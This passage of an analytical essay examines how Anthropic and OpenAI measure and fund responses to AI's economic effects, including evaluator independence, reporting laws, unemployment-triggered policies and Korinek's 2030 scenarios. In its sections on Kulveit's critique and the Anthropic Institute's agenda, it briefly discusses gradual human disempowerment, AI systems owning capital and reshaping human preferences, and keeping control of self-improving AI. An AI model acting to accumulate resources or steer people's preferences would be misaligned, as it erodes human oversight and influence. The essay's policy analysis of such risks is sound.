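An evaluator working inside a company may become too friendly with it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should hold no equity in the company and describes METR's access as "employee-like". METR took no payment for the assessment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, and other AI companies have also given METR access and tokens. The access is probably more important than the tokens, since METR could not do this kind of work without it.

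So far METR has been willing to disagree with Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about AI research, partly because of problems with the sample size and framing of a survey about model use. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but judged it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its own early-warning threshold. METR would have had much less reason to doubt the public report if it had not had access to the private one.

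Its criticism of the survey also applies to economic research. In an earlier METR experiment with early-2025 tools, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. Tools have improved greatly since then, but people may still be poor judges of how much AI helps them. The speed gains Claude users reported in Anthropic's survey are therefore weaker evidence of productivity than a timed comparison would be.

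Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that it is too early to talk about verification in AI safety because companies rarely make standardised claims that someone could confirm or refute. Economic data should be easier to audit in this respect, because an automation share has a definition and a person can read a conversation and check whether Claude labelled it correctly.

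For example, an outside team could label 1,000 randomly chosen conversations under strict privacy rules and publish only the error rate. If the rate were 9%, the margin of error would be about two percentage points, compared with nearly five for Anthropic's original check of 150 conversations. The team could also confirm how total use had changed without revealing the totals. Neither result would expose how Anthropic trains its models, so the company would have less reason to redact it. Users would still have to accept that strangers might read their conversations, and an audit limited to users who agreed to this might miss the most private kinds of use.

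### Laws that would require reporting

A company can end voluntary access to its data whenever it wants. A legal duty to share data would remove that choice, and if the duty applied to employers, it could also cover work done with rival companies' models or downloaded ones.

The leading US proposal is a bill from Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat. It would require certain companies and federal agencies to report regularly on AI's effects on their workforces, including layoffs and new hires (Axios, *Hawley and Warner introduce AI jobs bill*, 2025). The Labor Department would compile the information into a public report (Office of Senator Mark Warner, *Warner, Hawley to Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Track Number of Jobs Lost*, 2025).

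U.S. senators introduced the *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025) on 5 November 2025, and it went to the Senate's health, education and labour committee. It does not appear to have become law. Steptoe (2026), a law firm that tracks selected federal AI bills, listed only one enacted measure on 3 August 2026, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which deals with intimate images published without consent. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts* lists the jobs bill among six on AI's labour-market effects introduced in Congress in the year to 15 March 2026, and raises open questions about how well the bills would work.

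Even if the law requires companies to report how AI has affected their jobs, their answers may be inaccurate because it is hard to tell what AI caused. If a company buys an AI system, loses a major customer and cuts 100 jobs, one manager might attribute all 100 to AI and another none. The company might choose the higher number if it wants to impress investors, or the lower one if it faces a union. Reduced hiring is even harder to measure, because the company would have to estimate how many people it would have hired without AI.

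The bill would also track jobs much better than human influence over decisions. The wholesaler whose agent came to make 80% of its purchases without human review could truthfully report no layoffs. To detect that change, a law would have to require organisations to report which decisions they had handed to AI, how much money those decisions involved and whether people could still reverse them. Employers might resist reporting this more than they would resist reporting layoffs, since it could reveal how their businesses work.

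## What the programmes fund, and whether the concern narrows to jobs

Anthropic and OpenAI now propose and fund responses to AI's economic effects as well as measuring them. The spending is good evidence of which harms the companies take most seriously, because a large trial of income support costs millions of dollars, while publishing a question about human influence costs almost nothing.

### From small grants to a $200 million fund

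When the Economic Futures Program opened in 2025, Anthropic offered research awards of $10,000 to $50,000, plus $5,000 in Claude credits, for empirical studies that researchers could finish within six months. For its symposia in Washington and London, it asked for briefs of two or three pages on policies that a government or organisation could adopt within 18 months. These terms suited quick studies of hiring or productivity, but not a ten-year study of a ministry handing its work to AI.

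Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025) presents nine kinds of proposal from the Washington symposium, the company's advisers and independent researchers, without endorsing them. Abigail Ball and Oren Cass of American Compass, a think tank, suggested paying employers $10,000 a year to create formal trainee positions. Suchet Mittal and Sam Manning outlined a programme, starting at about $700 million a year, to help displaced workers if job losses became widespread. Proposals for the most severe disruption included government funds that own stakes in AI companies.

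Two of the nine touch on influence. The economists Lee Lockwood and Anton Korinek considered a future in which AI systems themselves consume much of the economy's resources, and suggested that governments might then have to tax computing hardware. Kulveit and colleagues fear a similar economy, although Lockwood and Korinek were concerned with how to raise tax revenue. Anthropic also noted that public investment in AI companies could "shape the sector's behavior" as well as spread its wealth.

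In June 2026, Anthropic committed a larger sum, $350 million, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay introducing its policy proposals. Of this, $200 million was for an Economic Futures Research Fund and $150 million was for a fellowship programme.

Most grants from the fund will be between $5 million and $30 million, so it can support roughly 7 to 40 projects of that size. Anthropic won't directly fund anything below $1 million, partly because it had found many small grants hard to manage. The larger sums allow experiments that the first awards could never have paid for. One suggestion is a "fire drill", in which researchers rapidly expand retraining and similar programmes across a whole state to see how well they would work in a crisis. The fund has five priorities:

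- how employers introduce AI, and whether it matters if workers help to design the systems
- retraining, job placement and new ways into professions whose junior tasks AI has absorbed
- income support for people who may be out of work for a long time
- giving people a financial stake in AI-driven growth before disruption arrives
- public spending on community jobs and on services such as legal aid

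The fellowship programme, Claude Corps, places early-career workers in nonprofits for a year. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic is spending $150 million to embed 1,000 AI fellows inside nonprofits*, 1,000 fellows will earn $85,000 each, plus benefits, at more than 400 organisations. Anthropic's *Program overview* describes their job as helping these organisations use Claude. The headline of a report by Gamboa (2026), *Anthropic is worth $965 billion and just hired 1,000 coaches for nonprofits*, includes the objection that "the fox can't guard the henhouse". The fellows get a job and useful experience, and the charities get help they probably couldn't afford. But the programme is likely to leave several hundred charities more dependent on one company's product.

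### Policies tied to unemployment

In its Economic Policy Framework of June 2026, Anthropic (2026) matched proposals for the United States to three levels of unemployment.

| Unemployment | Main proposals |
| --- | --- |
| About 5% | Investment accounts, wage insurance, training grants, tax credits for firms that keep and redeploy staff, job matching, easier licensing |
| About 10% | Longer unemployment insurance, help for workers in the worst-hit industries, payments to people who don't qualify for benefits or have used them up, measures to slow displacement |
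| Above historical peaks | Lasting income support, new taxes and redistribution, public funding for jobs in areas such as care and teaching |

Wage insurance tops up the pay of displaced workers who take a lower-paid job. The investment accounts would give people shares, including shares in AI companies. Anthropic wants the accounts to start early because they take time to grow. At a return of 7% a year, $1,000 becomes about $3,900 in 20 years but only $1,400 in five, so the accounts would do little for someone who loses a job soon.

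Anthropic is more cautious about the highest level. It names a basic income, public wealth funds and taxes on AI use as possibilities, but says it isn't ready to advocate specific policies. It also warns that some of its earlier measures could do harm if employment never recovers, because they would tie people's income more tightly to having a job.

Anthropic chose unemployment as the "primary trigger" because it is widely understood and regularly measured. It also tells governments to watch wages, underemployment, labour force participation and labour's share of income, but sets no thresholds for these. As Windfall Trust's *The AI labs measure how AI impacts work and suggest solutions* points out, the plan relies on better economic measurement. Anthropic wants the government to set up a unit to track AI's effects and to require AI companies, including Anthropic, to report on how customers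 use their systems.

The proposal that bears most directly on human influence is to slow displacement. If unemployment reached about 10% and the economy could not adapt, Anthropic would support regulations and incentives to manage the pace at which firms replace people. It argues that the rules would have to apply to every firm, since one that slowed down alone would lose business to the rest. The disempowerment argument relies on the same competitive pressure. The proposal's weakness is its timing, because by the time unemployment reached 10%, many firms would have reorganised around AI agents and could find it very expensive to go back.

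### OpenAI's proposals

OpenAI published a 13-page paper, *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, on 6 April 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that the paper called for a four-day week without a pay cut, incentives for firms to retain and retrain workers, and a public wealth fund that would give every American a stake in AI-driven growth. The Decoder reports that it also proposed higher capital gains taxes for top earners and corporate taxes on earnings from AI. The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026) also lists safety nets that expand automatically and plans for containing rogue AI systems.

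The first proposal in OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* is to give workers a formal say in how employers use AI. This comes closer to protecting people's influence than anything in Anthropic's framework, because it would give workers some power over the technology while they still have jobs.

OpenAI offered grants of up to $100,000 and up to $1 million in credits for using its models. The smallest grants from Anthropic's new fund will be ten times OpenAI's maximum. By 9 June, OpenAI had received more than 400 responses and was considering whom to fund, according to its *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026).

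Critics quoted in the headline of Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026) called the proposals a cover for "regulatory nihilism". A company can gain goodwill by supporting distant reforms that only Congress could enact, so the proposals are weak evidence of what OpenAI would accept in practice. They are better evidence of how it understands the problem, and its list goes somewhat beyond jobs and pay.

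### Three scenarios for 2030

Anthropic's research funding and policy ideas will also draw on an economic model, according to the company's interactive guide to the model, *What will our economic future look like?* The model comes from *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026). *Economic Scenarios* divides the economy's work into tasks, such as reviewing a contract, and treats each review as a separate piece of work that a person or AI could do. The model assumes that AI can do only the tasks of knowledge workers, who hold about 62% of jobs, and leaves out advances in robotics.

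Each scenario begins with assumptions about AI in 2030.

| Assumption | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of the economy's tasks that AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How much of the work in those tasks uses AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain on that work | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of that work AI does outright | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks for every 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |

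These values are illustrative, and Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to them. Some are based on Anthropic's tracking. Observed exposure is the starting point for how many tasks AI affects, and the automation shares in the Economic Index helped set the range from 50% to 90%.

In the substantial scenario, AI affects 30% of tasks and people use it for 40% of the work in them, so it plays a part in 12% of all work. The effect on productivity across the economy is approximately:

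labour's share of income × tasks affected × use of AI × gain = 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 ≈ 3%

The 0.45 is the 57% gain expressed as a logarithm. GDP rises by more than 3% because firms also invest in more equipment and computing power.

Knowledge workers who lose their jobs then have to look elsewhere, and in the model it is hard for them to change occupation. In the extreme scenario, searching outside their own group is only about a quarter as effective as in normal times. Their wages also adjust slowly, so firms lay people off before pay has fallen far enough to keep them employed.

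| Result in 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Knowledge workers' wages, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other workers' wages, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Labour's share of income (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment among knowledge workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
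| Unemployment among all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In the extreme scenario, labour gets 45.2% of an economy that is 32.4% larger than it would have been without AI. That amount is about 60% of the no-AI economy, so workers as a group earn almost exactly what they would have earned anyway, and the owners of capital receive the entire gain. This looks a lot like relative disempowerment, except that the owners may all be people, and the model can't represent people losing ground to AI.

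The model has no variable for human control over economic decisions, such as who sets a firm's goals or who can reverse its decisions. It assigns work to a person or to AI based on technology and cost. The share of work that AI does outright might have captured some of this control, but the productivity formula doesn't include it. If AI matches invoices without the bookkeeper, productivity rises by about as much as it would if AI helped the bookkeeper match them and cut costs equally, and the main difference in the model is who gets paid.

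Korinek and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They list "political economy considerations" among the forces they leave out, and they say their framework doesn't cover which institutions could share the gains. Outside economists, including Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, commented on a draft. According to Anthropic, reviewers objected that the model does not follow individual workers, that exposed occupations might grow, and that AI could speed up technological progress more than the model allows. None of the criticisms Anthropic lists concerns who controls the economy.

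### Testing the unemployment trigger

Anthropic's scenarios give reasons to doubt that unemployment is a good primary trigger. In the substantial scenario, labour's share of income falls by about four percentage points in four years, almost as much as it fell in the four decades after 1980. Yet unemployment is only 4.6%, a rate at which the policy framework would treat the economy as normal. Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 American adults about AI, and the typical answers implied an economy close to this one, so the future the public roughly expects would not trigger any of the stronger measures.

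The extreme scenario's unemployment rate of 11.9% would be higher than any annual average since the Second World War, but less than half the 1933 rate of roughly 25%. Whether it is "above historical peaks" depends on which peaks Anthropic means.

The trigger also works less well if wages adjust quickly. Korinek and colleagues reran the extreme scenario with fully flexible pay for knowledge workers. Those workers' wages were 42% lower than without AI, while overall unemployment was 3.1%, below its normal level of 3.8%. Employers rarely cut pay that fast, so this is a limiting case, but it shows that a government watching mainly unemployment could miss a large loss of income and bargaining power. Thresholds for wages and labour's share of income would largely fix this, and governments could base them on statistics they already publish.

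### What the measures protect

If influence were a major concern of these programmes, some of the money and policies should be aimed at it. The table sorts Anthropic's proposals by their main purpose.

| Mainly protects | Policy framework | Research Fund |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Income | Investment accounts, wage insurance, longer unemployment insurance, payments to people without benefits, lasting income support, redistribution | Unemployment insurance reform, long-term income pilots, stakes in AI-driven growth |
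| Employment | Licensing reform, retention tax credits, job matching, help for the worst-hit industries, slower displacement, public funding for jobs | Job placement, guaranteed jobs, paid community work |
| Skills | Training grants | Retraining, apprenticeships, new school curricula |
| Bargaining power | None | Trials of AI systems designed with workers |
| Political and economic influence | None | None, though income pilots would measure civic participation |

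Of the 13 measures in the framework, six mainly protect income, six protect employment and one protects skills. Some could reasonably fit another category. Slower displacement would also preserve bargaining power, for example, and shares can bring influence as well as income. But Anthropic does not give influence as the main reason for any of the measures.

The purpose of public ownership has also narrowed. In 2025 Anthropic noted that government stakes could both shape the AI sector and distribute its wealth, but the 2026 framework presents public wealth funds only as a way to redistribute. The framework explains how people might fund their investment accounts and when they could withdraw money, but not whether they would get a vote in the companies they partly owned. A wealth fund that let citizens elect the people who vote its shares would give them far more influence than one that paid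 the same dividend without that right.

### The case that the concern has narrowed

Anthropic says it concentrates on financial support because this is "the more tractable of the two problems". The other problem it goes on to discuss is the loss of work and the dignity that comes with it. So even the harder problem, which Anthropic's framework largely sets aside, is about jobs.

Financial support may also do little to preserve people's influence, and could even reduce it. Korinek and colleagues calculate that a transfer of about 9% of GDP, roughly the size of Social Security and Medicare combined, would restore knowledge workers' lost income in the extreme scenario. Suppose the bookkeeper used to earn $60,000 and now earns $35,000, and the government pays the other $25,000. The bookkeeper's total income is the same, but part of it now comes from a government that risks losing only a vote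 if it cuts the payment, while an employer who underpays risks losing a worker it needs. Kulveit and colleagues warn about this kind of dependence on a state that no longer needs people's taxes.

The forum essay *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* makes a similar argument and adds that labour-replacing AI would entrench those who already have power. Its author later added a note complaining that many readers thought the main concern was inequality between people. This suggests that the same narrowing can happen without any commercial motive, perhaps because inequality is more familiar.

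Alongside its economic framework, Anthropic published a second one on advanced AI, which covers transparency, independent evaluation and government power to block dangerous deployments. Gradual disempowerment could fall between the two. For example, the wholesaler's purchasing agent isn't obviously dangerous and hasn't put anyone out of work. In 2019, Zwetsloot and Dafoe noticed a similar gap between misuse and accidents.

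### Economists' assumptions

*Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens* (2026), by Jan Kulveit, who led *Gradual Disempowerment*, makes the strongest criticism of the economics itself. It argues that economists change the numbers in their models but keep the basic structure of the human economy. They usually assume that only people consume, that people's preferences are fairly stable, and that the state enforces property rights. Advanced AI could undermine all three assumptions. AI systems might own capital and spend money on their own goals, and they might change what people want as easily as parents change what a five-year-old wants. Property rights depend on who holds power, so economists who take those rights for granted are already assuming an answer to the question of who will hold power.

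Kulveit illustrates the danger with ten assumptions, each 60% likely to be right. If they are independent and the conclusion needs all ten, it has about a 0.6% chance of being right. The real figure could be much higher, because assumptions about politics and property tend to be right or wrong together, and some errors could cancel out.

In the comments, one economist largely agreed and said that journals make unfamiliar assumptions very hard to publish. Another commenter wanted clearer examples of conclusions that fail, and doubted that AI consumers would overturn predictions of explosive growth or a shrinking labour share. This is a good objection, because a model can be wrong about who consumes and still be right that wages will be a smaller part of the economy. A commenter who appears to be Kulveit replied, citing papers by Acemoglu and Philip Trammell as examples of the problem and Korinek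 as the main economist who avoids it.

Korinek has also spoken to researchers interested in disempowerment. *The Economics of Transformative AI* is the transcript of his lecture at one of their workshops on the world after AGI. Yet the model he and his colleagues built for Anthropic has no AI consumers and takes property rights for granted. This is defensible for a forecast that stops in 2030, and Kulveit accepts narrow models if their scope is clearly stated, as it is here. But if Anthropic used a model without politics to decide which policies and research to support, measures that protect influence would appear to achieve nothing.

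Economics can clearly describe some of what Kulveit fears, including relative economic loss. Restrepo (2025), who sits on Anthropic's advisory council, models a distant future in which computers can do all economically valuable work. In this model, labour's share of GDP approaches zero, while wages settle at the value of the computing power needed to reproduce a person's work. Such models leave out how a government or company would treat people who mattered so little to production.

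### The case for starting with jobs

A policy meant only to protect people's pay can also help them keep some of their influence. A person who can't pay the rent has little time for politics. Unemployment insurance lets people refuse bad jobs, and keeping people employed preserves the leverage that comes from being needed.

Dependence on the state doesn't always make people powerless either. American pensioners rely heavily on public money, and politicians are afraid to cut their benefits, though the state still needs other people's work and taxes. Oil-rich countries are a closer comparison because their governments can live largely on resource revenue. Saudi Arabia gives its citizens generous benefits and few political rights, while Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. This suggests that strong institutions can survive such a change if they are in place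 first, which is a reason to protect them early rather than to oppose income support.

Unemployment also gives governments something definite to act on, which none of the proposed measures of human influence yet does. Governments also face public pressure to act on it. Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) reports that more than 200 economists, executives and researchers signed an open letter in July calling for guardrails and for research into AI's likely economic effects. A company that asked Congress to protect "decisive coalitions" instead would probably not succeed.

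The best reply to the charge that the concern narrows to jobs is the Anthropic Institute's agenda of May 2026, which covers culture and the state as well as the economy. Anthropic asks what happens to a society's beliefs when much of the population consults the same few models, and whether AI will make surveillance cheaper or more effective. It asks how people could keep control of AI systems that develop their own successors. It also asks whether AI companies and governments could adjust the speed of AI adoption in each sector, much as central banks adjust interest rates. Anthropic expects the Institute's work to inform the trust that oversees the company's public mission.

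Anthropic has already done some of this research, including the studies of distorted judgement and of agents that steer professional analysts, so its concern extends beyond jobs and wages. The concern narrows when the company moves from research to action. The questions about influence have no dedicated $200 million fund and no thresholds, and the economic framework contains no policies designed mainly to address them.

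The Research Fund could change this without new rules, because Anthropic welcomes ambitious proposals outside its five priorities. A university could apply to run a trial in which some workplaces regularly practise taking work back from their AI agents and others don't. After two years, it would compare how well staff in each group can still overrule the agents. The trial would test influence directly, and it could easily cost more than the fund's $1 million minimum.
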